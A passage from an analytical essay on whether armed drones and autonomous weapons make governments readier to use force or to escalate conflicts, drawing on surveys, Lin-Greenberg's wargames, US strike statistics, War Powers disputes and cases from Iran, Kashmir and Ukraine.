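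This is a restraint on drone warfare that critics of drones often overlook. But it works only if the public hears about the dead, which it seldom does after strikes in Somalia, so voters who expect 3 percent and hear of none have no reason to be disappointed.

### Robots and Russian opinion

All of these experiments surveyed Americans. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, reports a survey of Russians in which robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention and moral arguments had the largest effect. A single hypothetical scenario cannot show that Russians are indifferent to losses, and people in an authoritarian country may not give a stranger their honest opinion about war.

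The Kremlin's behaviour suggests that it worries about losses. It keeps the number of dead secret, and after the call-up of reservists in September 2022 drove hundreds of thousands of people abroad, it turned mainly to paying volunteers. This is another way to keep the burden of war away from most families, and it has allowed the war to continue through hundreds of thousands of deaths. A government with enough money and control over the news may not need robots to avoid the political damage from casualties.

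The dissertation also contains a game-theoretic model in which two major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would make a rival of the United States only slightly readier to attack. The model does not explicitly include saving soldiers' lives among these effects, so it does not depend on casualty aversion and could apply to a government that ignores its voters.

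Some kinds of automation could also prevent war in this model. If robots let the United States mobilise more cheaply and made it likelier to win, its promise to defend the third country would be more believable and would deter an attack. The dissertation recommends investing in those two advantages instead of making the fighting cheaper. Like Fearon's bargaining model, the model shows what governments would do if they weighed costs as the mathematics assumes, and a survey of the public cannot test that.

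### Ten times as many strikes

According to Raman and colleagues, President Obama authorised a drone strike outside declared war zones every 5.4 days, ten times President Bush's rate. They interpret this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. Obama made a similar point, saying that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

The averages don't show that the steep increase began in 2008, Bush's last full year. Walsh and Schulzke report two strikes in Pakistan in 2006, four in 2007 and 34 in 2008. The number rose to 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010, then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Obama's 353 strikes in Pakistan over eight years average 44 a year, only 1.3 times Bush's total for 2008.

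Drone pilots faced no danger in any of those years, so their safety cannot explain why the number of strikes rose nearly ninefold in 2008 or fell after 2010. The rules changed at both points. In early 2008 the Bush administration began to allow signature strikes, having previously required that the target be a named leader. Officials later tightened the rules again. As strikes increased, the United States also had more drones, and militants based in Pakistan were attacking its growing force in Afghanistan. Obama had promised to bring troops home from Iraq, and some strikes may have replaced ground operations that would have been deadlier for soldiers.

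Pilot safety is still part of the explanation, because it is hard to imagine a president sending crewed aircraft over Pakistan every few days for years. A captured pilot would have caused a crisis in both countries. But cruise missiles don't endanger pilots either, and the United States used them only briefly against al-Qaeda in 1998. In 2000 a CIA drone, then unarmed, found a man in Afghanistan who matched Osama bin Laden's description. Nobody ordered an attack, and one difficulty was that he might leave while a missile flew hundreds of miles to reach him. The CIA then sought permission to arm the drone. Armed drones could watch a target and hit it within moments, which increased the number of possible strikes as much as the pilot's safety did.

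The number of strikes has risen again, though the danger to pilots has not changed. Strikes in Somalia increased in 2025 after Hegseth loosened the rules for them. Drones seem to make long campaigns possible, and the size of those campaigns depends on the rules.

### Hostilities without danger

The Libyan war of 2011 is better evidence that leaders use their soldiers' safety to gain freedom of action, because the Obama administration put the argument in writing. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit applies to "hostilities", which the law never defines, and officials denied that there were any in Libya. They cited the absence of ground troops, the lack of serious danger to American forces, and those forces' supporting role in a NATO operation, according to Just Security, an online law forum. They relied on a 1975 interpretation, in which government lawyers told Congress that hostilities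 meant active exchanges of fire with opposing units.

On that reading, an attack on people who cannot shoot back does not count as hostilities, however many of them die. Kahn started from a similar premise, that riskless killing is not really war, but he concluded that an army should then have less freedom to kill, while Obama's lawyers used theirs to give the president more.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's chief lawyer thought the law applied, but Obama sided with the White House and State Department lawyers who said it did not. In June 2011 the House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation, but it also rejected a bill to restrict its funding.

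Obama had other reasons to fight on. The UN Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians, Gaddafi's troops had threatened the city of Benghazi, and allies were doing much of the bombing. Presidents also tend to find a way around the time limit whatever the danger to their forces. In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it. Obama's lawyers might have found a different argument if they had been unable to cite the low risk to American troops.

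President Trump's administration has cited the low risk to American forces to defend a campaign that does not support any ally. In September 2025 American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that they said were carrying drugs. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on fighting without Congress's approval ran out in November, an official said that the law applied only to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to Roll Call's *WH* (2025). Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews could not reach any Americans. *Guilt by Association*, by the government watchdog group POGO, calls the 2011 Libya campaign the most direct precedent.

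The strikes had killed 64 people when the official made that argument. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts 73 disclosed attacks by 30 November 2026. After another strike the toll was at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026), so about three quarters of the dead were killed after the limit had passed. The military calls them "narco-terrorists", but the administration has offered little evidence for this and often does not name them.

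The boat strikes fit Singer's prediction more closely than Libya does. No ally had asked for help, no rescue was under way, and the coast guard could already deal with smugglers by stopping their boats and arresting the crews. Boarding a boat puts Americans at some risk, which a missile strike avoids. But the administration also wanted to look tough on drugs and claimed to be at war with the cartels, so it might have used crewed aircraft without drones. The legal argument would have been nearly the same, since it rests on the distance and the enemy's weakness. Walsh and Schulzke's respondents likewise saw little difference between drones and jets.

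The law does not require this reading. Just Security notes that administrations of both parties have routinely reported airstrikes as hostilities even when no American was in danger. A president who reports such strikes to Congress as hostilities in one year and denies that they are hostilities in another is choosing whichever reading is convenient at the time.

The 2026 war against Iran allows a rough comparison, because it put American forces within reach of Iranian missiles, and the White House could hardly claim that nobody was in danger. Instead, Trump told Congress on 1 May that the hostilities had "terminated" and so the deadline did not apply (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). In June the House voted to halt the war (Scripps News, *House approves war powers resolution, seeking end of US hostilities against Iran*, 2026). It had narrowly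 rejected a similar measure on the boat strikes the previous December.

Danger to Americans may explain part of why Congress opposed the war with Iran more than the boat strikes, though the war was also much larger and had far greater consequences for the rest of the world. Neither the vote nor the risk to soldiers kept Trump from fighting. In July he notified Congress that military action against Iran had restarted, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026).

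## Whether states with drones fight or escalate more often

Drones could make governments more willing to use force without causing more wars. A use of force becomes a war only if the other side retaliates and the fighting escalates, and drones may affect the decision to retaliate differently from the decision to attack.

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, hit a supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions on Turkey. Erik Lin-Greenberg uses the two incidents to introduce his theory of remote-controlled restraint in *Wargame of Drones* (2022).

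Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, argues that governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack and partly out of anger, and that both motives are weaker when they lose only a machine. A government can also deny the loss more easily when nobody has been killed or captured. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge losing drones over communist countries, even after its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals.

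Like critics of drones, Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, expects states with drones to launch military operations more often because leaders don't have to fear casualties, but argues that these operations are less likely to escalate. One reason is that drones show each side what the other is doing, which would reduce private information, a problem that Fearon considered one of the causes of war.

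### Seven teams and a missing aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested the theory with wargames. The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played the staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same crisis. Katunia, an invented country, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over an American ally's territory, and the wreckage had fallen inside Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

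All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. Two of the three also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for most statistics, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever Katunia had shot down, the chance that all three would land in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven.

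The scenario with a crew also had four deaths, so a follow-up survey of 158 American officers separated the effect of a crew from the effect of deaths. It varied whether the pilot died, was captured or came home safely, and offered five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Officers chose stronger responses for a crewed aircraft than for a drone even when rescuers had saved the pilot. They seem to react to an attack on a person, whether or not the person dies.

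The games measure only one step of escalation, because no live opponent played Katunia and it never replied. The players were also planners, and politicians might worry more about voters. The teams that lost a drone did not treat the loss as trivial. One planned to protect future drones with fighter jets and threatened to attack if Katunia fired again. The escorts would put pilots within range of the same missiles, and the team might feel bound to avenge the loss of a pilot.

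### Sending, shooting and hitting back

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey in which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked people about three steps in a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. They said whether they approved of sending the aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50 percent chance of losing it, and of shooting down the other country's aircraft there. They also said whether their country, after losing an aircraft, should shoot down the next enemy military plane to enter, crewed or not.

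The CNAS percentages are approval rates among 259 members of the American public. The last two rows of the table multiply these rates as if each were the chance that a government would act.

| American public, 2016 | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of sending it | 42% | 52% |
| Approve of shooting down the other side's | 45% | 72% |
| Approve of hitting back after losing one | 64% | 23% |
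| Sent and shot down | 19% | 37% |
| Sent, shot down and avenged | 12% | 9% |

On these figures, drones double the number of aircraft shot down but cut the number of retaliations by more than a quarter. But if having drones led a government to consider such flights over 40 percent more often, retaliations would rise overall.

The figure for sending crewed aircraft may also be wrong. CNAS writes that support for sending an aircraft "dropped by 10 percent" when it had a crew, and that the gap in support for shooting aircraft down was much smaller. But that second gap was 27 points (72 minus 45). If the gap for sending aircraft was in fact the larger one and the 10 percent figure is wrong, fewer than 25 percent approved of sending a crew. The chance of the whole sequence would then be at most 7 percent for crewed aircraft, lower than for drones, and the survey would support the critics.

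CNAS put the same questions to 656 people with more knowledge of military affairs, 48 percent of whom had served in the armed forces and 46 percent of whom had worked with drones. Their answers leaned the same way as the public's, but whether the aircraft was a drone made less difference to their willingness to send it, perhaps because soldiers are more used to accepting risk. Their views on retaliation nearly matched the public's. Across the survey, people who had served were more willing than others to retaliate for the loss of a drone, which is slight evidence against Lin-Greenberg's expectation about military decision-makers.

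In a sample of 263 people in India, respondents were also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but whether an aircraft had a crew made no reliable difference to whether they would shoot it down or retaliate. They were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone. CNAS suggests that the long conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir has made Indians used to border clashes. If so, drones would lead to more incidents but not more restraint in the kind of dispute where war is most likely.

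India and Pakistan have since provided a real example. Both now use drones constantly along the line that divides Kashmir, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*. In May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles into Pakistan. The two countries then attacked each other with large numbers of drones, struck each other's air bases, and agreed to a ceasefire within four days. These events don't show whether the drones let both governments respond without sending pilots across the border or escalated the fighting from the first missiles to the attacks on air bases.

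### The drone that Iran shot down

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites that night and then cancelled them. He wrote the next day that a general had expected 150 deaths, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said that it would have made a big difference if the drone had carried a crew. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

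Iran's choice of target also fits Lin-Greenberg's theory. An Iranian commander said a crewed American patrol aircraft had been flying nearby and that Iran had decided not to fire at it. Another wargame run by Lin-Greenberg suggested that people who do not fear retaliation are more inclined to shoot a drone down.

But the American government came closer to war over this drone than any of the four teams in the wargame. Officials had prepared the strikes, and Trump said he cancelled them ten minutes beforehand. A president who gave less weight to the 150 expected deaths might have gone ahead. Trump's account is also the main evidence that those deaths were his reason for cancelling, and he had other reasons to avoid a war, having campaigned against them.

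Six months later a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed, and on 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general, in Baghdad. Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops. Hours later Iranian air defences, on alert for an American response, mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The death of one American had led to an escalation that the loss of a $130 million drone had not, which supports the theory. But the boldest step in that escalation was a drone strike, and most of the people who died were airline passengers and crew.

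The theory is about how a government reacts to losing its own drone, and it gives no reason to expect restraint from the people a drone attacks. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The restraint of 2019 also didn't settle the dispute between the United States and Iran, which were at war by 2026.

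### More fights, smaller fights

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts that drones encourage leaders to use force, but argues that the resulting operations are less likely to turn into larger conflicts. The book extends the theory to more cases, combining the wargames with seven survey experiments and case studies of American spy flights in the Cold War and Israeli operations in Syria. In one experiment, officers were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian drone as a crewed jet that posed the same threat.

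Governments have behaved in much the same way. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, they intercepted the jets without shooting them down. Lin-Greenberg also suggests that a 1960 summit between President Eisenhower and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would probably have gone ahead if the American spy plane the Soviet Union had just shot down had been a drone, with no pilot to imprison.

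Lin-Greenberg warns that leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more confrontations, and does not claim that drones prevent war. In a review, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University objects that Lin-Greenberg's book never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a judgement about total violence. Drones might replace a few large clashes with a lot of low-level fighting, which could raise or lower the total. Alnajar also notes that Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones narrow the range of peaceful settlements two rivals could agree on, but omits this from the book's caveats when suggesting that limits on drone exports be rethought.

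The book's cases end in May 2022, so they leave out most of Russia's long-range drone campaign against Ukrainian cities. The book has one sentence on the hundreds of drones and missiles that Iran launched at Israel in April 2024. These attacks on a country's territory differ greatly from the single surveillance flight in the wargame.

Even before 2022, a drone could start an escalation. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and sent jets to bomb the base that had launched it, and Syria shot down one of the jets. Israel then reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, although the jet's crew had survived. Israel's largest response followed the loss of a crewed aircraft, as Lin-Greenberg would predict, but Israel had sent that aircraft in response to a drone.

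### Steadier borders or reopened wars

Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2016 that the drones of the time would matter little in conflicts between states, because they flew low and slowly and were easy targets for an army with good air defences. According to War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, they thought the United States could use drones so freely in places like Pakistan and Yemen because nobody there had such defences. They also thought drones could make disputed borders safer by letting each side watch the other cheaply (Disanto 2016), but warned that unclear rules about how to respond to a rival's drones could cause misunderstandings.

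The political scientist Jason Lyall reached the opposite conclusion in an essay from late 2020, which reappeared as Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*. Lyall argued that an army does not need every drone to survive if it can afford to lose some. During the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control towards Armenian positions. When Armenian crews switched on their radars, they gave away their locations, and Azerbaijan destroyed the radars with Israeli-made Harop drones, losing 11 biplanes. A Turkish TB2 drone cost about $5 million, while the Russian Pantsir air defence systems that such drones had been destroying cost about $14 million each. Lyall thought that countries with old territorial grievances would be tempted to reopen them, especially if they expected their advantage to be temporary.

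The wars since then have given both arguments some support. In Ukraine the TB2 did well in the first weeks, but Russian air defences then shot down many of them, as Horowitz and his co-authors would have expected. Ukraine turned to small, cheap drones, which are closer to Lyall's description. Neither army has been able to advance quickly under them, so a government hoping to seize land in a few weeks has less reason for confidence than Azerbaijan had.

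Drones can also stop an offensive. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025) describes Turkish drones as decisive in defeating the attack on Tripoli, Libya's capital, in 2020. But in February 2020, after a Syrian airstrike killed 36 Turkish soldiers, Turkey used TB2 drones to kill hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Syrian soldiers. Russia then asked for a ceasefire on Syria's behalf. Turkey was angry about the deaths of its soldiers, and drones let it retaliate without risking many more.

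The case that drones destabilise is stronger in civil wars, because they give rebels a kind of air force. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, cites figures showing that the number of non-state groups that had launched a drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023. It argues that this spread makes rebellion easier and foreign intervention cheaper.

Drone strikes may also move violence to new places. In *The drawbacks of drones*, a study of Pakistan, Gartzke and Walsh found that strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities, without reducing attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no clear effect on terrorism. This matches Gartzke's prediction that an enemy who can't reach the attacker's soldiers will look for easier victims, although the victims were Pakistani, not American.

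### Do countries that get drones fight more?

*The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, tested whether small states with armed drones have more or fewer international crises, using yearly data on pairs of countries from 2000 to 2020. A pair had a crisis in about 4 percent of years. With other factors held constant, having drones was associated with a crisis rate 0.9 percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

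The result is too imprecise to show that drones have no effect. Its margin of error runs from about 3.6 points below zero to 5.4 points above it, so drones could have prevented most crises or more than doubled their number. Hung suggests that drones may embolden some countries and protect others, and that the two effects cancel out.

The data also make protection hard to detect. Governments rarely announce when their drones arrive, so Hung dates a country's drones from the first time it used them in an attack. A country that bought drones, had no further trouble from its neighbours and never attacked with them would therefore count as having no drones. The analysis with controls relies on alliance records that end in 2012, which seems to exclude most of the years when drones were spreading.

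Even with better data, countries that expect a fight would still be the most likely to buy weapons. Countries with territorial disputes or terrorist attacks are more likely to seek drones. Lyall noted that nine of the next ten countries that forecasters expected to acquire armed drones had long-running territorial disputes or internal wars. These conflicts are a reason to worry about what those countries will do, but they also mean that drone owners would fight more than other countries even if drones had no effect.

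Suppose that 100 countries are in tense disputes and each has a 10 percent chance of war in a given year, while 100 calm countries each have a 1 percent chance. Sixty of the tense countries and ten of the calm ones buy drones. If drones change nothing, 8.7 percent of the buyers and 3.8 percent of the other countries go to war in a year. If drones halve the buyers' risk, their rate falls to 4.4 percent, which is still higher than the rate for the others. Researchers who compared the two groups would conclude that drones cause wars, even though drones had halved the risk for the countries that bought them.

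Comparing each country before and after it gets drones would help only partly, since a government may buy them because a dispute is getting worse. Changes in supply offer a better test. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, updated in November 2026, lists 24 countries that have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. (MALE drones are medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft such as the Reaper and the TB2.) Some had probably wanted drones for years but could not get them. Researchers could compare them with similar countries that Turkey refused, although Turkey may refuse the countries it thinks most likely to start a war.

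### Sixty-one conflicts

Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that the institute's 2026 Global Peace Index recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the Second World War. It also reports more than 181,000 conflict deaths in 2025. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which has counts of such conflicts going back to 1946, had already recorded 61 for 2024, so the two sources give the same record figure but do not show a further rise in 2025.

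The index's figure for deaths is probably too low. Meduza estimates more than 720,000 Russian deaths in Ukraine by September 2026, an average of over 150,000 a year. Adding Ukrainian deaths at the rate CSIS estimates brings the war's total close to 181,000 a year, without counting Sudan, Gaza or any other conflict. The index was published before hackers released the Russian records behind Meduza's estimate.

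The growth in conflicts does not closely match the spread of drones. Uppsala counted about 30 conflicts in 2010 and about 50 in 2015, when only eight countries had armed drones by Lyall's count. Over the next decade there were many more drones but only about ten more conflicts. Much of the early rise came from the wars that followed the Arab uprisings and from the spread of Islamic State, which Uppsala counts as a separate conflict in each country where it fights the government.

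Counting conflicts is also a poor way to test Lin-Greenberg's prediction. The Uppsala programme includes a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year, so a border clash that kills 30 people counts as much as the war in Ukraine, while shooting down ten of a neighbour's drones doesn't count at all. Drones could lower the total by keeping some small wars below 25 deaths, or raise it by helping a small armed group reach that threshold.

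### When the machine decides

Lin-Greenberg's results give some reason to doubt Simmons-Edler and colleagues' fear that small clashes between countries with autonomous weapons will grow into larger wars. A country that loses a robot has no deaths to avenge, whether a person or a program controlled it.

The results don't cover attacks that autonomous weapons might make on their own. When a person steers a drone, its owner can usually find out what happened and tell the other side whether the attack was a mistake. An autonomous weapon may hit something nobody intended, and its owner may not be able to say why. The country it hits could reasonably doubt that the attack was a mistake, and if soldiers or civilians have died, its leaders will face the same pressure to respond as after any other attack. Lin-Greenberg calls the effect of greater autonomy an open question.

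Burdette and colleagues at RAND argue that robots supplement soldiers more than they replace them and will remain costly, so leaders will still have strong reasons to avoid war. The war in Ukraine supports this for wars in which both armies have drones and robots. Both sides have used them on a huge scale and still lost a great many soldiers, and other governments can see those losses.

The reply is much less reassuring about attacks on opponents who cannot hit back. The American campaign against boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific needed a few aircraft and no large force of robots. Such attacks already take few resources, and they are the least likely to escalate because the targets cannot retaliate.
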